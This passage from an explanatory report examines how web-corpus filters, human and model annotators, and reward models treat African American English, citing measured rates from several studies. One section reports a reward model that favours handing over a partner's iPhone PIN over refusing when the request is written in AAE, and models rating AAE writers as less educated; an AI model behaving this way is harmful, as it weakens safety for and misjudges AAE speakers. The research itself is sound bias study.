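Suppose a woman in Atlanta wrote a blog post about her brother, partly in AAE, that included the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday". To get into C4, the post first had to be in Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. A program then had to identify it as English with at least 99% confidence, a demanding threshold given how poorly such programs recognised short AAE tweets. Other rules deleted lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words, and discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million.

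If the post got through all this, the blocklist would remove the whole page because of the word "ass". The list originally kept embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions. Wrongly suppressing a suggestion does very little harm, since the user can finish typing.

The blocklist cut C4 by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. The removed documents contained 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither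 offensive nor sexual.

To study dialect, Dodge and colleagues used the same census-based detector that Sap and colleagues had used on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the detector labelled as AAE and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it labelled as white-aligned. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later ran the detector on C4 again and counted 447,032 AAE documents before the blocklist and 280,604 after it:

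1 − 280,604 / 447,032 ≈ 37%

Neither study explains the difference between 42% and 37%, which may come from differences in how they prepared the text. By either figure, the blocklist removed AAE-labelled documents at at least about five times the overall rate.

Part of this gap comes from the method itself. The detector classifies a document by its vocabulary, and the blocklist includes words that are common in AAE tweets, among them a reclaimed form of a racial slur. The same word can therefore cause a page to be both labeled AAE and removed. AAE without blocklisted words would probably pass the filter much more often.

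### What a quality filter counts as quality

With a quality filter, no single word decides the outcome. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish text from Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from ordinary Common Crawl text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words of each kind. The classifier learns a weight w for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and then computes

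P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w × x)))

Here x is how often the word or pair occurs and b is a constant. Words more common in the chosen examples tend to get positive weights. A page scores 88% if the sum in the inner brackets is 2, and 12% if it is −2. The rebuilt classifier correctly identified the origin of about 92% of new text, which shows that it can identify Wikipedia, books and popular links, but not that it can identify good writing.

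Gururangan and colleagues ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools to find out whose writing scores well. They matched 968 of the schools to official data on their students and surrounding areas. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect by itself. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was about 1 point higher out of 100 where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

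Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. A cheerful profile of a pupil about to graduate scored 0.1%, while a report on Nike's advertisement with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 99%. The blog post about the brother, which is personal and probably short, would score low whatever variety of English it was written in.

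The results for race are less clear. When Gururangan and colleagues added each school's racial make-up to an analysis that held local wealth and education constant, only the share of Asian pupils had a significant effect on scores, not the shares of Black or Hispanic pupils. Schools with more Black pupils could still have lower scores overall if they are in poorer areas. Pupils probably also write mostly in Mainstream US English for a school newspaper, so the study can't show how the filter treats AAE.

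The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Among essays from an English test for foreign students, those about advertising averaged 74%, while those about whether ideas matter more than facts averaged 4%. This gap was far larger than the one between essays with high and low marks.

Lucy and colleagues found similar effects of topic when they ran ten filters on a page from each of their 10.3 million sites. Removing the 10% of pages that a copy of the GPT-3 filter scored lowest removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the 10% it scored highest kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on most of the filters. The researchers had also expected organisations to score higher than individuals because they have professional editors, but organisations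 scored lower.

A few of their results may relate to gender. A filter based on Wikipedia removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the overall rate. Yet two programs that check whether a page is in English gave unusually high scores to pages by people who called themselves "mummy". These writers may have written about family life, which Wikipedia has little about.

### Do filters remove more women or more men?

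Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this directly by applying seven filters to their Common Crawl samples and counting how many mentions of each group the filters removed. The table shows four of the filters.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
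| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The blocklist and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women at higher rates, while the quality filters removed mentions of men at higher rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the harm to women. They give less weight to the quality filters because these left most toxic sentences in place. That is a good reason not to rely on quality filters for safety, but they still affect who remains in the corpus. The published figures imply that the blocklist would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. Using both would probably increase women's share.

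The blocklist causes only a small drop, but it changes which women remain. Among the Western women whom the blocklist and the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The occupations of the removed men were much like those in the whole sample. The filters partly did what their makers intended. The experiment removed only the sentence containing a listed word, but C4's makers removed the entire page, so the real losses would be larger.

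### How much AAE is left?

Deas and colleagues ran the dialect detector on 12 open corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, a baseline containing only educational text. They used samples of the four largest corpora. The table shows seven of the 12.

| Corpus | Documents | Labelled as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
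| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |

The top figure is the least certain. Its margin of error is 0.09 percentage points, and the published number of AAE documents in the sample would give about 0.39%.

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the make-up of the US population and conclude that AAE is badly underrepresented. They are right, but the population is a poor baseline, because many Black Americans don't use AAE, and those who do may write in Mainstream US English when they make a website. The number of documents also matters for what a model can learn. Dolma's 0.12% amounts to 3.1 million documents, though Dolma contains hundreds of other documents for each of them.

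The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is more informative, because FineWeb-Edu contains only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational. The share of AAE in FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. A low share is expected because few textbooks are in AAE, but developers who train on educational text to improve their models' exam scores also lose nearly all of the AAE.

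Three linguistically trained AAE speakers checked the detector's labels by reading 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of AAE in fewer than half of the documents it had labelled as AAE. The detector was less accurate when its confidence was higher.

| Detector's probability of AAE | Share in which readers found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
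| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The readers saw only documents with a probability of at least 50%. These make up at most about a fifth of the documents labelled AAE in C4, so the error rate for the rest is unknown. The detector can also miss AAE, for example when a long article in Mainstream US English quotes a conversation. The shares in the table could therefore be too high or too low, but no plausible correction would make AAE common.

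This problem also weakens the best-known result about filters. Deas and colleagues took AAE-labelled and white-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2 and scored them with 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen of the filters gave the white-aligned documents higher average scores. But the AAE-labelled documents were those with an estimated AAE probability of at least 80%, and people who read C4 documents in that range found AAE in less than a third of them. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, much of the "AAE" was keyword lists, which a filter should remove. The AAE-labelled documents were also shorter on average, and the researchers did not match the two sets for topic.

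Two of the three filters that did not favour the white-aligned documents used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia's editors write in Mainstream US English. Topic may again be the explanation, since Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-based classifier gave high scores to pages about music, and the AAE-labelled documents were full of musicians' names.

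Deas and colleagues separately tested the filters on text of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of AAE conversations from CORAAL higher than hip-hop lyrics or tweets. This suggests that ordinary spoken AAE might score fairly well if it were on the web, but very few people post transcripts of their conversations, and better filters would not supply them.

All these corpora are open. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports, those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention how their developers filtered harmful text. The share of African American English (AAE) in the largest companies' corpora is therefore unknown.

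### Lyrics, adverts and the case for filtering

Some of the AAE that remains in C4 is a poor guide to how people speak. About 12% of the AAE-labelled documents share a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are genuine AAE but differ from everyday speech. The readers thought that 51% of the texts in which they found AAE features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person. Others were posts by companies borrowing the style, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

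The readers also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a language model to write. The figure for stereotypes is very weak evidence, because the readers did not agree on which texts deserved the label. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.75 for the presence of AAE features and −0.02 for stereotypes. The −0.02 is imprecise, because each pair of readers judged only about 14 of the same texts for stereotypes. The researchers had deliberately left "stereotype" undefined to learn how each reader understood it.

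There is a good case for some filtering. The open web contains a lot of pornography, abuse and repeated boilerplate, and a model trained on unfiltered web text would learn to produce more of the same. C4's blocklist did remove some demeaning text, since readers judged texts to be inappropriate or stereotyped more often in the version without the blocklist than in the filtered version. Black users don't benefit from a corpus that has more AAE only because it has more mockery of AAE. Some writers would also prefer to keep their pages out of a company's training data, and a filter that removes those pages does not wrong them.

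Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in Mainstream US English. But a model needs African American English (AAE) in its training data to understand it, even if it never writes it. The blocklist protects people only crudely. It removed "I saw his ass yesterday" but kept insults spelled with asterisks. It also changed the grammar of the remaining text. The absence of "is" or "are" was the most common AAE feature before the blocklist was applied and much less common afterward.

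### Text written by models

Machine-written text was in these corpora before chatbots existed. Google Patents, the website that supplied the most text to C4, uses software to translate foreign patents into English. Dodge and colleagues estimate that up to about a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. Developers now also use language models to write training examples, and many web pages contain text from chatbots.

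This could narrow the variety of language in two ways. A rare construction may drop out by chance. If it occurs in a fraction f of sentences, the probability that n generated sentences contain no example is

(1 − f)^n

If a construction occurs once in 10,000 sentences, the probability that it never appears is 37% in 10,000 generated sentences and almost zero in 100,000. Random losses are therefore a problem for small specialised datasets but not for a corpus of billions of pages.

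A consistent preference is more serious, because a larger dataset doesn't dilute it. In Dunlap and McCoy's interviews, GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" about a third as often as people did. If each new model learned only from the previous one's interviews and fell short by the same proportion, the rate would drop from 30 per 10,000 sentences to 11 and then to 4. In tweets, where GPT-4o-mini overused habitual "be", the same process would raise the rate from 44 to 88 and then to 176. Training on model-written text could therefore remove AAE from one kind of writing and caricature it in another.

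The same reasoning applies to gender. Finkley and colleagues compared animal stories written by people and by GPT-5.1. If a collection drew half of its gendered characters from each source, 14% would be female, down from 25% with people alone. Mixing in human text reduces the skew but doesn't remove it. Neither experiment trained a new model on the output, so these figures measure the skew in the text, not how much of it a later model would learn.

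Language models can shape a corpus by selecting its documents as well as by writing them. A classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of educational value selected the documents in FineWeb-Edu. The dialect detector labelled 15,907 of the 1.8 billion selected documents as AAE.

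## How do human labels and preferences build a disparity into training data?

Annotators in several studies readily labeled text in African American English (AAE) as offensive, and classifiers trained on their labels repeat the pattern. The labels depend on the available categories, the instructions, and who the annotators are, although the evidence for that last factor is weaker for AAE than for racist posts. Preference data can pass such judgments on to chatbots. Reward models are less accurate on text with AAE features, but it isn't clear that they generally give AAE lower scores.

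### Labels made for another variety

Someone has to decide which labels exist before anyone can apply them. A dependency parser, for example, learns from sentences that people have linked and labelled by hand under a fixed scheme. It links each word in a sentence to the word it belongs with and labels the relation, such as subject or object. Universal Dependencies, a common scheme, links "are" in "you are with me" to "me" and labels "are" as a linking verb. A speaker of African American English (AAE) can write "u wit me", which has no verb to link.

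Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018), in *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*, extended the scheme to cover such sentences. They linked "u" to "me" as its subject and left out the link for the verb, so the sentence counts as complete. They labelled habitual "be" as an auxiliary, like "would", and treated "bouta" ("about to") as a main verb, because the scheme already treats "going" in "going to" that way. They then labelled 500 tweets, half of which the census-based dialect detector had classed as AAE-like and half as white-aligned.

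The researchers used these tweets to test two parsers trained on mainstream English. The table shows the share of words that each parser linked to the right word with the right label. A tagger is a program that marks each word's part of speech before the parser runs.

| Parser and additions | AAE-like tweets | White-aligned tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDPipe, standard tagger | 43.0% | 57.0% | 14.0 |
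| UDPipe, standard tagger, word vectors from Twitter | 45.5% | 61.2% | 15.7 |
| UDPipe, Twitter tagger | 50.2% | 56.1% | 5.9 |
| UDPipe, Twitter tagger, word vectors, synthetic examples | 59.9% | 68.1% | 8.2 |
| Deep Biaffine, Twitter tagger, word vectors, synthetic examples | 59.9% | 70.8% | 10.9 |

Replacing the standard tagger with a Twitter tagger more than halved UDPipe's gap. The standard tagger marks details such as tense and number, while the Twitter tagger uses broader categories and was built for tweets, so the test can't show whether the simpler labels or the more suitable training text helped. Much of the improvement came from words with spellings such as "dat" and "ova". Of the 80 such words in the tweets, the parser handled 13 correctly with the standard tagger and 49 with the Twitter tagger. For sentences without "is" or "are", it found the right subject in 24 of 44 cases with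 the standard tagger and 31 with the Twitter tagger.

As with speech recognisers, a smaller gap does not always mean better service for AAE speakers. In the last two rows of the table, both parsers score 59.9% on the AAE-like tweets, and UDPipe has the smaller gap only because it does worse on the white-aligned ones. Blodgett and colleagues point out that equal accuracy may still be preferable when a program counts opinions, since unequal errors would distort the count.

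These parsers are now obsolete, as is the one in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, which scored 80.4% on white-aligned tweets and 64.0% on AAE ones. Chatbots don't need a separate parser, but every labelled dataset still uses a set of labels, which can lack a suitable one for what AAE speakers write.

Offensive language poses the same problem. In 2017, Davidson and other researchers published a dataset of 24,783 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The offensive category was meant to keep tweets that merely contained a rude word from being labelled hate speech. One such word is a reclaimed form of a racial slur that many Black Americans use casually. Waseem and others objected that it was wrong to call this word offensive at all, given how widely speakers of African American English use it.

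Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, accept much of this criticism but ask what should happen when a white user directs the word at a Black user. A label based only on the text can't distinguish the two uses. When they trained a classifier on the 2017 labels, it classified 58% of AAE-like tweets containing the word as hate speech and 42% as offensive. The extra category therefore gave many of these tweets a less severe label, but almost none were classified as inoffensive.

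### From labels to classifiers

In a 2019 paper, Sap and colleagues studied this dataset and Founta and others' larger dataset of about 100,000 tweets. They compared the annotators' labels with the dialect detector's estimate of how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. The correlation was 0.42 for the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger one. The label "hate speech" had almost no correlation with AAE (−0.06).

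The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The false positive rates below are calculated by treating the annotators' labels as correct.

| Label | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, white-aligned | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

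The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, yet it was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. It was wrong on only 5.7% of AAE tweets overall, so the tweets not called offensive can make up at most about 12% of the total (5.7 / 46.3). Annotators must therefore have called at least about 88% of the AAE tweets offensive. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

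Such a high share of offensive labels reflects how the researchers chose the tweets as much as how the annotators judged them. The researchers searched Twitter for words from an online list of hate speech terms, some of which are common in AAE, so AAE tweets often entered the dataset because they contained a listed word. Sap and colleagues also scored tweets with Perspective, and its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 in this dataset but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The correlations in the labelled datasets are therefore a poor guide to how often annotators would object to ordinary AAE.

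The classifiers still treated AAE differently outside those datasets. In a general collection of tweets, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The difference was smaller in tweets by people who had stated their race, with averages of 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This is consistent with the classifier reacting to dialect, because many Black authors write some or all of their tweets in Mainstream US English.

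Davidson and colleagues extended the comparison to five datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each and ran it on tweets by people who wrote mostly in either AAE-like or white-aligned language. The table gives one label from each dataset.

| Who labelled the training data | Label | AAE-like tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
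| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowd workers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and others | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The classifiers flagged more AAE-like tweets for every label in the table. The only clear exception among all the labels in the study was racism in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which the classifier almost never predicted.

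Two words could explain part of the gap. The reclaimed slur appeared in 2.25% of the AAE-like tweets and 0.15% of the others, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier trained on the American crowd workers' labels flagged almost every tweet with either word as offensive or hateful, so the two words can account for about 3 points of its 14-point overall gap. Other words must explain the rest, but the study didn't identify them. No one labeled the test tweets for actual abuse, so the comparison can't rule out that abuse was more common in one set.

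Ordinary testing misses this kind of bias because it treats the annotators' labels as correct. Suppose annotators label 1,000 harmless posts in AAE and 1,000 in Mainstream US English, and wrongly call 100 of the AAE posts and 40 of the Mainstream posts offensive. A classifier that reproduces every label has a false positive rate of 10% for AAE and 4% for Mainstream US English, but it scores 100% against the labels, with no false positives. A classifier that recognised all 2,000 posts as harmless would score only 93%, because it would contradict 140 labels.

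Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect hate speech while discouraging it from relying on signs of AAE. It produced substantially fewer false positives on AAE text and performed only slightly worse at detecting hate speech. Even that small loss may be overstated, because a classifier that stops copying the annotators' mistakes will disagree with some of the labels used to score it.

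### What the annotators are told

An experiment can separate the effect of the annotators' judgment from that of the choice of tweets, which the correlations can't do. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group judged every tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

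| What the workers saw | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Telling workers a tweet's dialect cut the share of AAE tweets they thought could offend someone by about a fifth, and telling them the author's likely race cut it by more than a quarter. The dialect label had no clear effect on whether workers found the tweets offensive themselves. The wording of the question made at least as much difference as the extra information. Workers who saw only the tweet said "yes" far more often when asked whether it could offend anyone than when asked whether it offended them, so two teams that worded the question differently could collect quite different labels from the same people.

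Besides the label, workers with the extra information received instructions explaining that the reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" are usually harmless in AAE. One example for the group that saw the author's race was "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", marked as not toxic. The instructions also warned that people whose answers differed greatly from what the researchers wanted might get less work in future. Some workers may have changed their answers only to comply.

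Compliance may be enough for a company that only wants better labels, but it is unclear whether the labels improved, because there was no independent record of which tweets were harmless. The workers may have stopped objecting to "I saw his ass yesterday", or they may have become too reluctant to call any Black author's tweet offensive. Researchers would need to have AAE speakers judge the same tweets and check whether the instructions removed only the mistaken labels.

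The method also depends on the detector's accuracy. If it mistakes a white teenager's tweet containing a slur for AAE, the instructions will encourage annotators to excuse the slur. A platform could avoid guessing the author's race by teaching annotators about the dialect and its common expressions before they start.

### Who the annotators are

Another approach is to choose different annotators. In 2016, Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label tweets, assuming they would recognise racism and sexism better than crowd workers. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on the activists' labels and found that it still flagged AAE-like tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. They suggest that activists may be prone to the same biases as everyone else.

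That is possible, but the dataset is weak evidence about activists. Its tweets came from a collection that Waseem and Hovy gathered with 17 search terms. In their own dataset from that collection, two users wrote 70% of the tweets labelled sexist, and one user wrote 99% of those labelled racist. A classifier trained on such a collection may learn the habits of a few people, no matter who labels the tweets.

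A more direct test is to have people with known backgrounds and beliefs rate the same posts. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did this in *Annotators with Attitudes*, with 641 Americans and 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE without swearing or racism, and five contained swearing only. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard questionnaire on racist beliefs.

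The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between people. People with higher scores rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation. Replacing annotators who hold racist beliefs would therefore do much more to catch racist posts than to protect harmless AAE, at least when the AAE contains no swearing.

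In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, some of them vulgar. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist.

The annotators' race made no clear difference to their ratings of AAE in either study, though the researchers had expected white annotators to rate it as more toxic. Only about 83 of the 641 participants in the first study were Black, too few to rule out a modest difference. Race is also an imperfect proxy for knowing AAE, since some Black annotators don't speak it and may share the common view that it is bad English. A project that wants annotators who understand AAE should therefore recruit for that knowledge rather than assume Black annotators have it.

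*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a study by Gold and Zesch in which women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist. If most annotators are men, a classifier trained on their labels will miss more of the posts that women consider sexist.

A classifier's scores can match some people's judgments better than others'. Sap and colleagues compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores and found that, on AAE posts, the scores matched women's ratings of racism better than men's. They also matched white annotators' ratings slightly better than Black annotators', though that difference could be due to chance. The analysis, which the researchers call a pilot, doesn't show whose labels Perspective learned from.

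People who use insults playfully face a similar risk. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens may greet friends with words that are insults elsewhere, and white nationalists can write politely about excluding people. When developers filter pretraining corpora with such classifiers, they also remove text wrongly scored as toxic.

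### When the annotator is a model

Developers increasingly use language models to label data because models are cheap and fast. Human judgment still shapes these labels, since the models learned from human text and often from human labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 models from nine organisations on matched texts in AAE and Mainstream US English. All 19 rated the AAE version as less professional in tone and its author as less educated, by statistically significant margins. Eighteen rated the AAE version as more toxic.

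The average gap was much larger for professional tone (0.77 points) and education (0.69) than for toxicity (0.09). A model that labels offensive posts may therefore do less harm to AAE speakers than one that grades job applications or selects "well-written" training examples. As the paper argues, nothing in the grammar of AAE justifies a lower rating for professional tone, but "professional" also describes what employers expect, and a model could reflect that expectation accurately. The lower rating for education is harder to defend, because many educated people speak AAE. As in the matched-guise tests, the models inferred something about the writer that the content didn't support.

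Models used as judges may prefer Mainstream US English to African American English (AAE) partly because they favour text that resembles their own output. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research in which such models preferred their own output and, more generally, text with low perplexity. Several open models give Mainstream US English lower perplexity than AAE, so a judge with this preference would tend to pick the Mainstream version of two equally good answers. That research did not test AAE, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

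*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared profiles of how models label content for moderation with profiles of human annotators from different groups. When the models' profiles came from three datasets other than the annotators', the models consistently agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When both sets of profiles came from the same dataset, the pattern varied from model to model. Region is not the same as race, and the result doesn't show that the models were wrong. But a developer who replaces a varied group of annotators with one model will lose some groups' judgments more than others'.

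### Preference data and reward models

For preference data, annotators choose between two answers instead of labeling text "offensive". According to Mire and colleagues, most popular preference datasets provide little information about their annotators, and the datasets behind the reward models they studied contain very little AAE. A reward model trained on such data has few examples of what makes one answer in AAE better than another.

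Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A model is right if it scores the better answer higher. The researchers then converted the prompts and answers into AAE with software that applies rules, such as removing "is" or changing spellings, and repeated the test. Every model became less accurate, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

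Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When a user requested their partner's iPhone PIN in Mainstream US English, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer containing a PIN, but it scored the refusal lower when the request was written in AAE as "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Training a chatbot with that reward model could make it less likely to refuse unsafe requests from people who write in AAE.

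The researchers also tested whether reward models generally score AAE lower than the same content in Mainstream US English. All 17 models did so on the machine-translated text. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models scored Mainstream US English higher, while nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference.

This difference suggests that much of the penalty in the first comparison came from the translation. AAE speakers had earlier rated the spelling software's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness on average. One translated answer invited the user to "uploat" blood test results. A reward model that penalises clumsy text will score such an answer low whether or not it penalises AAE.

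The dialect detector's estimates support the same conclusion. Software translation raised the average estimated share of African American English (AAE) in the better answers only from 6% to 10%, while the human-written AAE texts averaged 39% and their Mainstream counterparts 19%. If the reward models were penalising AAE itself, they should have penalised the human-written AAE more heavily and more consistently than the translated answers. But the detector relies on vocabulary, so it may have missed grammatical changes in the translations.

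The human-written pairs aren't a fair test either. Most of the AAE texts were original tweets and the Mainstream versions were translations of them, so the AAE may have been the livelier writing this time. The tweets also had no prompt, whereas reward models normally score answers to a question. Together, the two comparisons don't establish a general preference for either variety. The evidence for the drop in accuracy has the same weakness, because it also relies on translated text. Settling both questions would require AAE speakers to write prompts and answers themselves and choose the better answers.

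*The Dialect Tax* (2026), a later study, supports this caution with findings that a single figure for "bias against AAE" would hide. All but two of the reward models it tested had an overall preference between AAE and Mainstream US English, but every model's preference changed direction from one kind of task to another. Words found only in the dialect versions received higher scores on average than words found only in the Mainstream versions. Reward models built on one version of Llama favoured Mainstream US English on average, but favoured AAE if the starting model had already had instruction training.

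### Which biases reach the chatbot?

Not every difference in reward scores affects training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model the same answer twice and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. The answer scored 0.24 points higher on average with white instead of Black in the prompt, and also 0.24 points higher with male instead of female.

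GRPO, a common training method, compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt about a white person gets an extra 0.24 points, this doesn't change the ranking of those answers or what the chatbot learns.

A second effect does change the ranking. Answers that a model had written for the "white" prompt gained 0.33 points when scored under that prompt instead of the "Black" one. Answers written for the "Black" prompt gained only 0.15. Half the difference between these gains is the bonus an answer receives for matching the prompt it was written for:

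(0.331 − 0.153) / 2 ≈ 0.09

For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. Training with this reward model therefore encourages a chatbot to adapt its answers to the stated race or gender. The reward score doesn't distinguish between questions where this could be useful, such as one about a medical risk that differs between women and men, and questions about careers, where it could teach the chatbot to suggest different jobs to equally qualified people.

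The same reasoning applies to dialect. A preference for Mainstream US English affects training when a chatbot answers the same prompt in both that variety and AAE. Mire and colleagues tested this case, and all 17 models scored the Mainstream answer higher even when the prompt was in AAE. This result again relies on translated text. Many AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to imitate them, so a preference for Mainstream answers may harm them less than the loss of accuracy does.

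### Should disagreement be averaged away?

Most datasets store a single label for each item, usually the majority's. Taking the majority tends to cancel out independent mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, but when most annotators would make the same mistake, hiring more people from the same pool makes the wrong label more likely. Suppose 60% of the available annotators would call a particular harmless AAE post offensive. One annotator chosen at random will mislabel it 60% of the time, the majority of five will do so 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85% of the time.

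Recruiting a representative sample helps only to a limited extent, because the majority will still decide most labels. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited people from different demographic groups to compare chatbots, then weighted their answers to match the census. This corrects for having too few people from a group. It also lets researchers compare groups, which the paper recommends because an overall score can mask disagreement. But a group that makes up 13% of the population will have about 13% of the weight in the overall score.

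*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that not every preference depends on identity. Ten people judged each of a large set of everyday situations, producing about 23,000 ratings, and the share of answers that supported a given trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. But similar averages can hide opposite judgments. If women approve of one action and reject another, and men do the reverse, both groups approve half the time. The paper also doesn't break its results down by race.

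Some disagreement among annotators reflects no considered view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often invent an answer on the spot when asked about something they have no opinion on. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Treating every unusual label as a minority viewpoint would therefore preserve a lot of noise.

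Dropping annotators who often disagree with the majority is a common way to remove noise, but it would also remove minority annotators, such as a careful AAE speaker who keeps marking harmless posts as harmless. It is safer to identify unreliable annotators by showing them the same item twice and checking whether they contradict themselves. This keeps annotators who consistently disagree with the majority, because they may know something the others don't.

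Sap and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' backgrounds and attitudes, and training models to predict how judgments vary instead of a single label. Keeping the individual labels makes such training possible, and anyone who wants the majority label can still calculate it. If a dataset's makers keep only the majority label, no one can recover the individual ones from it. But a record of an annotator's race, politics and answers to a racism questionnaire could identify them, so broad categories are better than detailed profiles.

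A platform that keeps a record of annotators' disagreement must still decide whether to remove a post, but it can ask why they disagree. AAE speakers know what "I saw his ass yesterday" means, while many of the other annotators are guessing, so the two groups' votes shouldn't count equally. When everyone understands a joke and only some find it cruel, no group has better knowledge, and the platform has to choose whose objections count.

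## How can test sets hide a gap or keep it in place?

Developers usually judge a system by its average score on a test set. When only a few test items come from a group, the average hides how badly the system serves that group. Developers who use the average to choose between versions also gain little from serving the group better. Tests designed to detect bias compare groups directly, but many have faults, and some still use names from a 1998 psychology experiment.

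### What an average rewards

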